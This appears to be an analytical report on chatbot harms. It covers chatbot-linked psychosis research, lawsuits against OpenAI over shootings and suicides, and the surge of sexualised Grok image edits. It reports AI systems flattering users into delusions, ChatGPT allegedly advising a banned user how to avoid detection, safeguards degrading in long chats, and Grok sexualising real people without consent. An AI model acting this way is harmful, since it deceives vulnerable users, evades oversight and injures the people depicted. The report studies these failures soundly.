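Sharma and colleagues also found that, among conversations users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, which fits OpenAI's experience with user feedback. These conversations became more common among rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. The increase may reflect changes in Claude or in which users leave ratings, and the researchers could not say which mattered more.

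### Patients' records

Psychiatric records, unlike chat logs, describe people whom a clinician has examined. Aarhus University's *New research* describes a Danish study in which researchers searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". In 38 patients, chatbot use seemed to have made their illness worse, most often by strengthening delusions. Staff had not routinely asked patients about chatbots, so the researchers could find only cases that someone had written down. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, the psychiatrist who led the study, called these "the tip of the iceberg". The records also described 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that might help them, such as for company or to understand their symptoms.

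Researchers at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in the United States identified 28 cases of what they called AI psychosis, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Как прошло исследование о влиянии ИИ на психику* (2026). These cases made up 0.013% of the center's psychiatric patients, which implies a total of about 215,000 patients. Like the Danish percentage, this one is limited by what clinicians wrote in their notes.

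The researchers also judged what part the chatbot had played. In 18 cases it amplified ideas that were already distorted, and in six it was the object of the delusion. In three it triggered symptoms in people who had been healthy, and in one it helped construct the harmful story. Such judgements are hard to make afterwards from notes, but they suggest that chatbots more often worsen a crisis than start one.

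Seventeen of the 28 patients were having their first psychotic episode, a much higher share than among patients who used AI in neutral ways. *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) reports this as a sign that people in a first episode may be especially vulnerable to a chatbot that agrees with them. But the chatbot did not necessarily start the episode. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who already believed that online media were sending him coded messages when he was referred for treatment. He started spending most evenings alone with a chatbot only later, while his symptoms improved little on medication.

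### Cause, amplifier or help

People who think chatbots can cause a mental health crisis cite cases of users with no known history of mental illness who became deluded after long conversations. Mills Rodrigo notes that this evidence is anecdotal. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* supports the claim theoretically, with a formal model in which even a perfectly rational user can become confident of something false. For example, suppose someone gives a strange idea a 10% chance of being true and assumes that a chatbot is twice as likely to confirm a true idea as a false one. After five confirmations, correct reasoning from that assumption puts the chance at 78%. But if the chatbot would have agreed either way, its replies gave no information about whether the idea was true. This argument shows that a chatbot could mislead a healthy person, but it doesn't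 measure how often that happens.

Østergaard is mainly concerned about people who are already ill or becoming ill. He argues that a chatbot's tendency to agree helps consolidate paranoid or grandiose delusions, and that people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder should be cautious about using one. A Russian expert quoted in Kommersant's *Исследователи в США описали влияние чат-ботов на развитие ИИ-психоза* (2026) goes further and denies that AI can make a healthy person paranoid. *AI psychosis is not a new threat* points out that earlier patients believed that radio, television or websites were sending them messages. But the commentary also notes that a chatbot, unlike a radio, answers fluently and may encourage the delusion.

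A person may be prone to delusions all their life and never have a crisis. If such a person has one after weeks of flattery from a chatbot, and would otherwise have stayed well, the chatbot caused the crisis even though the vulnerability was there before. The two positions therefore differ mainly over how many people would have stayed well without the chatbot, which can't be determined from a patient's record. A crisis may also have several causes at once. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties whose mania was brought on by drugs, while a chatbot supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice.

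*The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use chatbots, is more sceptical than either side. It notes that "AI-associated psychosis" is not an established diagnosis and concludes that the existing reports can't show that chatbots cause psychosis or even worsen it. That is a fair reading, because the case reports have no comparison group. The experiments on flattery show that agreement from a chatbot can make people surer of themselves, so the proposed mechanism is plausible. But those experiments dealt with everyday quarrels, and it would be unethical to test whether a chatbot can make someone psychotic.

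Others stress what people would lose without chatbots. Of the American teenagers who had a major depressive episode in 2023, 40% received no treatment, so for many of them the alternative to a chatbot may have been no help. In the study of Americans aged 18 to 24, those who had used a chatbot for their mental health in the past month were more likely than non-users to turn to friends or family, though no more likely to see a professional. This is evidence that chatbots don't always replace other people, but sociable people may be more willing to seek all kinds of help.

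The strongest evidence of benefit that Moore and colleagues cite is a randomised trial in which a chatbot designed for therapy reduced symptoms in adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders. The comparison group was people on a waiting list, which is a weak test. The trial shows that a chatbot can help, but the result may not apply to ChatGPT, a general-purpose product with different instructions and far less supervision. The month-long trial by OpenAI and MIT could not show whether ordinary chatbots are better than no chatbot, because every participant used one.

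Østergaard is unimpressed by the trials of chatbot therapy so far and wants new ones to be as rigorous as those for other treatments. A chatbot could help users on average and still seriously harm a few of them. If it made one user psychotic for every thousand lonely users it made feel slightly better, a trial of 200 people would have less than a one in five chance of including anyone it harmed, so the chatbot could do well in the trial.

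## What lawsuits show about monitoring after release

Trials and surveys estimate how chatbots affect large groups of people, while a court has to decide whether a chatbot harmed one person and whether its maker should have prevented it. Courts can also order a company to hand over internal records, which researchers and journalists can't do. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, counted more than 30 suits against AI companies over suicides, shootings and other harm involving chatbot users, most of them about ChatGPT. Another 30 were filed on 2 September 2026.

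### How much weight court documents deserve

A lawsuit starts with a complaint, in which the plaintiff's lawyers set out what they hope to prove. They choose which messages to quote, sometimes from thousands, and the company chooses its own in reply. A complaint may also describe events that haven't been proven. In October 2026, James Gates sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had helped his wife plan to kill him. According to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, prosecutors had dropped the criminal case against her in April because they considered the evidence insufficient. Gates may still win, since a civil court requires less proof than a criminal one, but his complaint alone can't establish what ChatGPT did.

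Complete chat logs, internal messages and sworn testimony are stronger evidence, though they usually reach the court later. When a company asks a judge to dismiss a suit early on, the judge assumes the allegations are true and considers whether they would amount to a valid legal claim, so a decision to let the suit continue does not show that the judge believes them.

The number of lawsuits is a poor measure of harm because one event can lead to many suits. A single shooting in Canada had led to 41 suits against OpenAI by November 2026.

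### The account OpenAI banned

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people, six of them at a secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. Eight months earlier, OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account for breaking its rules on violent content but had not told the police. She opened a second account, which OpenAI says it did not know about until after the shooting. OpenAI has acknowledged these facts, so they are better established than the rest of the case.

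The plaintiffs, who include victims' families, survivors, the school district and the province, allege that two employees who reviewed the messages saw a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026). They add in the September 2026 complaints that officials responsible for public relations, including Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, overruled the safety staff. One plaintiff makes this claim "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something believed but not known first-hand.

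Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told Bond that Lehane had no part in the original decision and that public relations played no role. The investigators report to Kwon. In the parts of his statement that Bond quotes, he did not say whether they had recommended a report.

OpenAI's automated monitoring worked the first time, identifying one dangerous user among hundreds of millions. The company's response was weaker, because a banned user can open another account, and if the company doesn't recognise her, it can't use the earlier warning. Either the system missed any warning signs in the second account, or it flagged them and nobody linked them to the first.

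Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret* summarises a report by the magazine Mother Jones that the user was banned for messages about an attack on a famous shopping mall. Mother Jones also reported that ChatGPT later advised her on how to avoid being caught again. If the full logs confirm this, ChatGPT undermined the monitoring that OpenAI relied on to find users like her.

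### Deciding when to call the police

OpenAI's policy is to notify the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", according to NPR's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT*. The company concluded in 2025 that the shooter's account did not meet this threshold.

Any threshold will produce false alarms, because attackers are so rare. Suppose that 100 of 800 million users are planning an attack, and an automated system flags 90 of them along with one in 10,000 of everyone else. Reviewers then have to read the messages of about 80,000 harmless people, such as crime novelists and angry teenagers, to find the 90. If they clear 99% of the harmless people and recognize 80% of the attackers, they will report 72 attackers and 800 harmless people, so about 11 of every 12 reports will be mistaken.

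Such reports could still be worthwhile. Let p be the chance that a user is really planning an attack, q the chance that a report would lead the police to stop it, L the harm an attack would do, and c the harm of a needless police visit. Reporting does more good than harm on average when

p × q × L > (1 − p) × c

If an attack is 10,000 times as bad as a needless police visit and the police would stop one attack in ten, a report is justified whenever p exceeds about one in 1,000. These numbers are invented, and c could be much larger than it seems. A police visit can be dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis, and people who fear one may stop telling anyone about their violent thoughts, including people who would have accepted help.

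The shooting came eight months after the ban, so OpenAI may have been right that the danger was not imminent in June 2025. In that case it applied its rule correctly, but the rule was badly suited to slow planning. Requiring an imminent threat reduces false alarms but also excludes attacks that are months away.

OpenAI argues that it could not have foreseen this attack. In a November 2026 motion, it said that use of the account fell from about 30 messages a day between January and October 2025 to about three a day from November. It also said that none of the more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. That is a good reason to doubt that anyone could have predicted the target. However, the company had to decide whether to call the police months before use fell, and officers can question someone without knowing where she might attack.

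Judging the decision fairly also requires knowing how many similar accounts OpenAI had banned without telling the police, and what their owners did afterwards. If only one owner out of thousands went on to commit violence, the reviewers had much less reason for alarm than the outcome suggests, but the decision looks far worse if it was one out of ten.

OpenAI also faces complaints that it reads too much of what users write. Two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action, a suit on behalf of a large group, alleging that outside firms reviewed millions of conversations and that the company had misled them about privacy (Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*). A company can meet both demands if it tells users plainly who may read their messages and when it will involve the police. Even then, closer monitoring means more strangers read about the private lives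 of people who have done nothing wrong.

In April 2026, Altman wrote to the community that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement". He acknowledged that OpenAI had known about the account and not reported it, but he did not concede that the account had met the company's threshold for reporting, that the law required a report, or that a report would have prevented the shooting.

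Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, wants the law to require companies to report violent threats. He left before the Tumbler Ridge decision and did not witness it, but he is right that the company currently sets its own threshold for reporting. A reporting law would need to be precise, because a company penalized only for missing an attacker would have reason to report thousands of harmless users to protect itself.

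### Safeguards in long conversations

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in 2025. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, his parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged him to take his own life. OpenAI says that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he tried to get around its safeguards. The company has acknowledged that these safeguards can "degrade" in long conversations.

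A safeguard has more chances to fail in a long conversation even if its failure rate stays constant, and the risk is greater if the safeguard weakens along the way. If 1% of replies to a suicidal user are dangerous at first, but the rate rises to 5% after 100 replies, the next 200 will contain an average of ten dangerous replies instead of two. A developer that tests only opening messages will miss the increase. In Anthropic's tests on self-harm, for example, the model without a system prompt scored much lower in long conversations than on single messages.

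The 100 referrals to help suggest that OpenAI's safeguard often worked. But they also mean that ChatGPT repeatedly detected signs that a boy was in danger and kept replying to him. ChatGPT made the referrals in its replies, so OpenAI's staff may not have known about them. A system could have alerted a person after the fifth or tenth referral, using information that ChatGPT was already producing. Outsiders can't tell how many of his messages about suicide got a poor reply, because OpenAI filed the full transcripts under seal.

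OpenAI denies that it caused the teenager's death and attributes any harm to "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT. According to *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan*, the company said that he had a history of depression and suicidal thoughts before he used ChatGPT, and was taking a medication that could worsen such thoughts. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, responded that OpenAI had no explanation for what the chatbot told him in his last hours.

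His medical history makes it harder to prove that he would have lived without ChatGPT, and researchers face the same difficulty when they study whole populations. But a company can be liable for a death even if its chatbot was not the only cause. The misuse defence is less convincing, because companies can be responsible for misuse they should have foreseen. Years earlier, OpenAI's staff had examined how a model answered questions about suicidal thoughts, so they knew that vulnerable people might ask such questions.

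### What the plaintiffs have to prove

Most of the suits rely on a few legal theories. The details differ between states, but the main requirements are similar.

| Theory | What the plaintiff has to prove | Main point in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Defective design | ChatGPT is a product, its design made it unsafe in a foreseeable use, and the defect contributed to the harm | Whether a chatbot is a product |
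| Failure to warn users | The company knew or should have known of a danger, gave no adequate warning, and a warning would probably have prevented the harm | Whether a warning would have changed what the user did |
| Negligent failure to alert the police | The company had a duty to protect other people, acted unreasonably, and a report would probably have prevented the harm | Whether any such duty exists |
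| Deceptive safety claims | The company misled consumers about something important to them | Whether its assurances were misleading |

Under one common test, a product's design is defective if the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. In a suit described by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a law blog, the plaintiff argues that GPT-4o failed this test because OpenAI designed it to put engagement ahead of safety. The evidence that user ratings helped a sycophantic update reach the public supports part of that argument. But a plaintiff also has to show that the design caused a particular injury, and a model can be too flattering without having caused a user's violence.

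OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a changing online service, not a product. If a court agrees, plaintiffs have to prove that the company was careless or rely on another legal theory. Otherwise, they can win a design claim without proving carelessness.

The claim about the police faces a different obstacle because American law does not generally require anyone to protect strangers from another person's crime. California makes an exception for psychotherapists whose patients make serious threats, and Mark Stacey, the husband of a Tumbler Ridge victim, cited that duty in October 2026. OpenAI replied that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. OpenAI's reviewers saw only messages from an account and did not know the user as a therapist knows a patient. But they thought the messages serious enough to ban the user, so OpenAI knew far more than a telephone company knows about its customers'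 calls.

OpenAI says that it could not have known what the gunman in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University was planning, and that it had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). If that is correct, any failure there was in detection, unlike in the Tumbler Ridge case, where the system detected the user and people decided what to do.

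The company also argues that the US Constitution protects conversations with chatbots as free speech. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, rejects the idea that chatbots are defective products and worries that strict regulation could make them less useful to people who need them. He told NPR that it is often unclear what causes someone to commit an atrocity.

### The states' lawsuits

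In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI over safety. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, accused the company and Sam Altman of misleading parents into thinking that ChatGPT was safe, according to the Los Angeles Times article *‘People are getting hurt’*. He wants OpenAI to pay and to guarantee parental controls.

On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. The attorneys general allege that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims, used flattery and simulated human emotion to make people dependent on ChatGPT, and collected children's data without proper consent. The complaints cover violence, suicide, delusions, dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice. The states are seeking fines and orders against misleading safety claims, and some want OpenAI to delete children's data, according to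 the Indian newspaper Mint.

Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found that the eight states suing the company shared lawyers and that large passages of their complaints were identical, so the lawsuits may not reflect eight separate investigations. The states also cite lawsuits by families, whose claims remain unproved. Their strongest material comes from OpenAI's admissions, such as those about its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face. They also accuse the company of insufficient testing, an accusation it had already disputed over GPT-4o.

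Texas sued OpenAI the same month under its Deceptive Trade Practices–Consumer Protection Act, alleging that the company advertised ChatGPT as reliable and safe while releasing an undertrained product without adequate safeguards. FOX 7 Austin's *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors* quotes OpenAI's reply that it has worked closely with experts to improve ChatGPT and wants rules for the whole industry, "not just one company". Responding to the eight states, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said that no system is perfect and pointed to protections for different age groups.

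Under consumer law, states generally have to prove that a company misled the public. They can therefore avoid the hardest question in the families' cases, which is whether a chatbot caused a particular death. A victory for the states could force OpenAI to change its advertising and product without establishing how many people, if any, ChatGPT had harmed. It could also discourage companies from making vague promises of safety. The disclaimers that ChatGPT has carried since its launch may help OpenAI's defence, but a warning about wrong answers does little to prepare a parent for a chatbot that encourages a delusion.

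California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued in November, mainly over the Hugging Face attack. His suit concerns an internal test more than the monitoring of ordinary users. *DI agentų veikla atsidūrė teisme* (tv3.lt) reports that OpenAI objected to being singled out for a problem that every major AI laboratory faces.

### Rulings up to December 2026

One of the most important early rulings came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a suicide involving Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters. The defendants compared it to earlier, unsuccessful suits over songs and films. Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss the case in May 2025, writing that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech", according to the legal newspaper Daily Journal. She did not decide that the chatbot had caused the death, and her ruling does not bind judges in California. NPR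 reported in April 2026 that a Character.AI case over a teenager's suicide was in settlement talks. A settlement can compensate a family sooner, but it usually leaves the disputed facts undecided.

A federal judge also let a suit over a murder-suicide in Connecticut continue while a related state case went ahead (The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). OpenAI had asked the judge to dismiss or pause the federal suit because the two cases overlapped. The judge was ruling on which court should hear the claims, and did not decide whether ChatGPT was to blame.

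Courts had not yet ruled on other requests in late 2026. In September, Florida had asked its court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and the court had not ruled when Știrile ProTV's *Marile companii de IA, date în judecată* reported on the case. On 25 November, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) described the company's latest attempt to end the Florida State University suits. According to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, many of the families' cases in California's state courts have joined a single coordinated proceeding, and it was still unclear on 1 December whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible in them.

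The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs won a ruling on evidence on 3 December, when Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected all three of OpenAI's arguments for keeping the shooter's conversations secret. OpenAI had cited the Canadian police investigation, privacy rules in British Columbia and a US law on stored communications. According to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026), no Canadian authority had formally asked for secrecy, and the province, itself a plaintiff, opposed it. Corley ordered the release of the complaints on 8 December with few redactions, mainly of instructions for making weapons. She gave both sides a further three weeks to propose redactions to the full chat records, which the province and school district said contained more than 29,000 messages.

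On 17 December, she was also due to hear OpenAI's request to move the litigation to British Columbia. Mediation had already failed, and the province's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for walking away (The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026)).

The chat records should show whether the quotations in the complaints are accurate and how ChatGPT answered a user who, as Corley noted, identified herself as a minor with mental health problems. The court will need OpenAI's internal messages, or testimony from the people involved, to learn what the reviewers recommended in June 2025 and whether anyone overruled them.

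## Grok's image editor and the effect of opening a tool to everyone

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has an account on X, the social network xAI owns, and replies to users who mention it. On 29 December 2025, X gave users a feature for altering photos of real people, according to The Independent. Many used it to make women and children in photos appear undressed, in bikinis or in sexual poses, often without their consent. Grok posted its pictures publicly, so researchers could count them within days, whereas outsiders had to wait for a court to release the private chat logs in the OpenAI lawsuits.

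### What changed at the end of December

Tools for undressing people in photographs already existed. A New York Times analysis, *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), mentions Mr. Deepfakes, a forum that hosted 43,000 fake sexual videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) describes a 4chan board where users ask strangers to make sexual images of a particular person. The researchers collected 80,366 posts containing images or videos there over 41 days, about 2,000 a day. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* reports that dedicated undressing apps "make millions and reach millions". Marsh notes in *Sexualized images on X* that people promoted such tools on X itself.

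Grok, too, could already make such images seven months before the surge. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a study of the technology behind them, cites a May 2025 news report that Grok would publicly edit pictures on X to remove women's clothes. In late December X made the editing easier, and two days later Musk made it famous by sharing a Grok picture of himself in a bikini.

The available totals can be used to roughly separate these two events. Conger and colleagues report 311,762 Grok images in the nine days before Musk's post and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that studies online hate and disinformation, used a total of 4.6 million for a period that also included 29 and 30 December. The difference between the two larger totals suggests about 200,000 images on those two days.

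| Period | Images of all kinds per day, roughly | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| 22–28 December | 16,000 | |
| 29–30 December | 100,000 | The editing feature |
| 31 December–8 January | 490,000 | Musk's post and the craze that followed |

On these figures, daily volume rose about sixfold when the feature launched and another fivefold after Musk's post. The 100,000 figure is uncertain because it comes from subtracting two rounded totals used by different groups. But even if Grok had posted all 311,762 of the earlier images on 29 and 30 December, the daily rate afterwards would still have been three times the rate on those two days. Some of that growth might have happened without Musk's post, since a new feature takes a few days to become known.

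The number of people on X can't have grown thirtyfold in ten days, so the average user must have been requesting far more images than before. This supports the stronger claim that wide access can raise the rate of harm as well as the number of people exposed to it. But Grok had already been available on X for months, and the rate rose sharply only when the editing became easy and everyone could see others doing it.

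### Price, ease, audience and imitation

Grok took less effort to use than the older tools. Someone who wants a picture on the 4chan board has to find a stranger willing to make it, whereas a user on X could type a few words under someone else's photo. For *Grok Unleashed*, a report by the nonprofit AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. Of these, 95.3% were replies to other posts, and 97.5% of the replies came from someone other than the author of the original post. At least a quarter of the 50,000 posts were requests for an image.

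A separate collection of 20,000 Grok images from the same week came from about 8,500 users, an average of 2.4 images each. The collection was incomplete, so each user's total may be higher, but it suggests that thousands of people took part, not just a few heavy users.

The edits were free until 8 or 9 January, which would have attracted people who were curious or malicious but unwilling to pay for an undressing app. The effect of free access is hard to judge because X never offered an equally easy paid version during the surge.

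Posting the pictures publicly made each one more harmful. A picture from an undressing app may stay on one person's phone, whereas Grok's appeared under the victim's post, where her friends and followers could see it. Publicity also helped end the abuse, because journalists and regulators could see it too. Indicator quotes a Telegram user who complained that "too many people using grok under girls post are gonna destroy grok fakes" and thought people should make them in private groups.

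Public replies also encouraged imitation, because each picture showed readers that a similar request would work. Bouchaud found cases in which a teenager, usually a girl, posted a photo of herself and asked Grok for a harmless edit, such as depicting her as a ballerina. Other users, mostly men, then asked Grok to degrade or sexualise her, and it complied. Several of these requests appeared under a single post.

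X could have measured these effects separately by giving the feature to a small random group, with some members receiving their images privately. Even a simple staged release would have shown the company what people were typing. But a staged release would have understated the eventual problem, because crazes spread when people see what others are making, and few people would have seen the results.

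Some users may have switched to Grok from other tools, in which case abuse increased less than Grok's output did. They can't all have come from the 4chan board. The newspaper estimated that Grok posted about 200,000 sexualised images of women a day, 100 times the number of posts with any image or video on that board. The undressing apps are much bigger than the board, but nobody can tell how many customers they lost to Grok without figures on their use during those weeks. The comparison also doesn't account for severity, because many of Grok's pictures showed people in swimwear, while the older tools typically produced nudity.

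### Two estimates that mostly agree

The newspaper estimated that Grok posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. CCDH's estimate of 3 million covers sexualised images of anyone, not only women. Bouchaud's earlier sample provides a third measurement.

| | Conger and colleagues | CCDH | Bouchaud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period covered | 31 December–8 January | 29 December–8 January | 25 December–1 January |
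| Images examined | 525,000 from 1–7 January | Random sample of 20,000 | 20,000, not exhaustive |
| What counted | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of men, women or children | Anyone in minimal attire, such as underwear |
| Share of images | At least 41% | 65% | 53% |
| Estimated total | 1.8 million | 3 million | None |

Conger and colleagues used one AI model to find images containing women and another to decide whether they were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026) reports that CCDH also combined AI classification with manual review. CCDH counted an image as sexualised if it showed someone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual.

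The two totals differ mostly because they cover different groups of people. According to The Independent, CCDH's figure included almost two million images of women, close to the newspaper's 1.8 million. The two extra days made little difference, because Grok posted far less before 31 December.

CCDH is not a neutral party, since Musk sued it in 2023 over its research on hate speech on X. A court dismissed the suit, and an appeal was pending in January 2026. The newspaper's similar result is therefore a valuable check. Other researchers got very different numbers. Copyleaks, a company that detects AI content, saw about one nonconsensual sexualised image a minute on 31 December, while CCDH's total works out at 190 sexualised images a minute, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Copyleaks called its figure conservative, and it covered only images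 the company observed. At the other extreme, the researcher Genevieve Oh calculated that 85% of Grok's images were sexualised, according to TechSpot.

The estimate for children is less certain. CCDH classified 12,995 of its 20,000 images as sexualised, and 101 of them as likely to show children, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports. Each image in the sample stands for about 231 on X:

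101 × (4.6 million ÷ 20,000) ≈ 23,000

CCDH's estimate for children rests on only 101 cases, so chance alone could put the true number anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. Judging age from a picture is a larger problem, because a small change in where reviewers draw the line between 17 and 19 could change the count a great deal. Bouchaud used a Google model to find images of people who looked 18 or younger, then checked those by hand and found 30 of young women or girls in minimal attire. At that rate, the total for all 4.6 million images would be about 7,000. The dates and definitions differ, so this does not prove that CCDH's figure is too high, but the number of children is much less certain than the number of women.

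### Sexualised images and illegal ones

These researchers could not tell from a picture whether the person in it had consented. Musk shared a picture of himself in a bikini, and Indicator noticed that by the second week a sizeable share of the visible images seemed to come from adult content creators who asked Grok to undress them for publicity. The estimate of three million is therefore of sexualised images, not victims, and one woman may appear in many of them.

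Whether an image is legal usually also depends on what it shows. Indicator doubted that bikini pictures would qualify for removal under a new American law on intimate images. CCDH counts swimwear as enough to make an image sexualised, so some of its three million images may have been legal in many countries even without consent. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes all 23,000 images of children as child sexual abuse material, but CCDH's criteria don't establish that. Ofcom, the British media regulator, says more cautiously that Grok's sexual deepfakes of adults and children "may amount to illegal content".

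A picture can cause harm even if it is legal. On 5 January, one woman replied to a sexualised picture of herself, "Immediately delete this." It may matter little to her that the edit left her in a swimsuit rather than nude.

### What happened when X narrowed access

X first restricted image creation by Grok's account to paying users, on 8 January according to Conger and colleagues or 9 January according to The Independent. On 14 January, X added technical limits meant to stop all users, including paying ones, from using the account to edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothes.

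Conger and colleagues write that the paywall significantly reduced the number of images, but they do not give a figure for the days that followed. The timing suggests that the restriction worked, but the craze may have been ending anyway, as Indicator had expected. Several governments had already threatened action, which could have scared off some users, and others may have moved to Grok's separate app and website, where outsiders cannot count images. Even if the paywall did cause the fall, the figures would not show whether people were put off by the price or by the loss of anonymity from linking a means of payment to their account.

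Researchers could have learned more by counting requests as well as images. The requests were public posts, so researchers could have repeated Bouchaud's collection after each restriction. If users had kept asking at the same rate while Grok posted fewer images, the restriction would explain most of the drop. If both had fallen together, the cause would be harder to identify, because people stop asking once they learn that a request no longer works. If sexual requests had fallen but requests for harmless edits had not, that would suggest that outrage or fear of punishment had played a part.

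It is easier to judge whether the technical limits changed Grok's behaviour, because a tester can send the same request before and after the change, regardless of how popular the craze is. By 22 January, Grok's account mostly did not respond to requests to put women in bikinis, but it would still put them in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. The company had been more successful at blocking requests for bikinis than at stopping users from altering strangers' clothes.

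The limits on X also did not apply to Grok's app and website, where Conger and colleagues found that users could still generate sexual content in private. Engadget reported that the app still undressed real people in images. According to an October CNA report, Reuters tested Grok after the restrictions and found that it still made sexualised images of people even when the user said those people had not consented. These tests show that the safeguards could fail, but do not measure how often they failed for the public.

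Ofcom gives a more favourable account. It says xAI responded to the regulator in January by blocking pictures of real people in revealing clothes on the separate Grok service too. Both accounts could be true if the blocks came after the tests, covered only some countries or were easy to get around.

Some of the images that Grok had already posted stayed online. CCDH found that 29% of the sexualised images of children in its sample, or about 29 of 101, were still on X on 15 January, according to South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images*. X or the users who had requested the images had therefore removed most of them, but a stranger could still have found the others a week or more after Grok posted them.

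### How the company handled the warnings

Unlike ChatGPT's flattery, this fault was easy to test for. A tester needed only a photo of a clothed woman and a request to put her in a bikini. Journalists had reported in May 2025 that Grok complied with such requests. In August, xAI had added a "Spicy Mode" for adult content, so the company knew that people wanted sexual images from its products. It is not publicly known whether anyone at xAI tested the new editor with such requests before 29 December.

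*Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that by 3 January Grok's account had posted, "We've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them." The chatbot may have generated this sentence itself. If so, it is weak evidence of what the company's managers knew. But the complaints were public by then, and the first restriction came at least five days later. At the average rate for the period, Grok would have posted about 2.4 million images in those five days, including a million sexualised images of women by the newspaper's estimate.

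X could have switched the feature off at once because it controlled the software. OpenAI began withdrawing its flattering update four days after releasing it, while X took ten or eleven days to limit the editor to paying users and 16 days to restrict what they could make. X also had a reason to keep the feature running. Nikita Bier, its head of product, announced on 6 January that engagement over four days had been the highest in X's history. He did not mention the images, and his announcement does not prove that X delayed on purpose.

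Accounts of decisions inside the company are second-hand. Indicator cites a CNN report that Musk had complained about restrictions on Grok's image and video generation at a meeting before the surge. Vergnolle cites The Washington Post, which reported from internal documents that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

X and xAI did not respond to the newspaper's questions. X said publicly that it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and nonconsensual nudity, and that it removed illegal content and suspended accounts. It also warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. Users who sexualised a child's photo are responsible for it, but a company can punish them only after the picture exists. With thousands of people making requests, it is far more practical to have the software refuse.

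### The missing risk assessment

The Digital Services Act, a European Union law, requires very large online platforms to identify, assess and reduce the serious risks of their services. X had submitted three annual reports under this law. Vergnolle, a legal scholar, found that none of them mentioned or assessed Grok as a possible risk. One described the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item" because X considered its controls adequate. The sections on protecting minors dealt mostly with checking users' ages and limiting children's access, which doesn't protect children whose photos are altered by someone else.

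Vergnolle examined the legal and technical links between Grok and the social network X. She concluded that Grok was either part of X's service or a related system, so the reports should have covered it. X might argue that Grok is a separate product. As of December 2026, Vergnolle's full study was forthcoming and no regulator had ruled on the question.

A report written earlier in 2025 could not have assessed an editor that did not yet exist, but the law also requires a specific assessment before a platform launches a feature that significantly changes its risks, according to The Brussels Times' *EU opens fresh probe into X over sexually explicit images*. X had some notice that the European Commission, which enforces the law on the largest platforms, was interested in Grok. Sigmalive's *Έρευνα στα συστήματα συστάσεων Grok και X βάσει του DSA* reports that the Commission had asked for information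 about the chatbot in September 2025, partly because of antisemitic posts.

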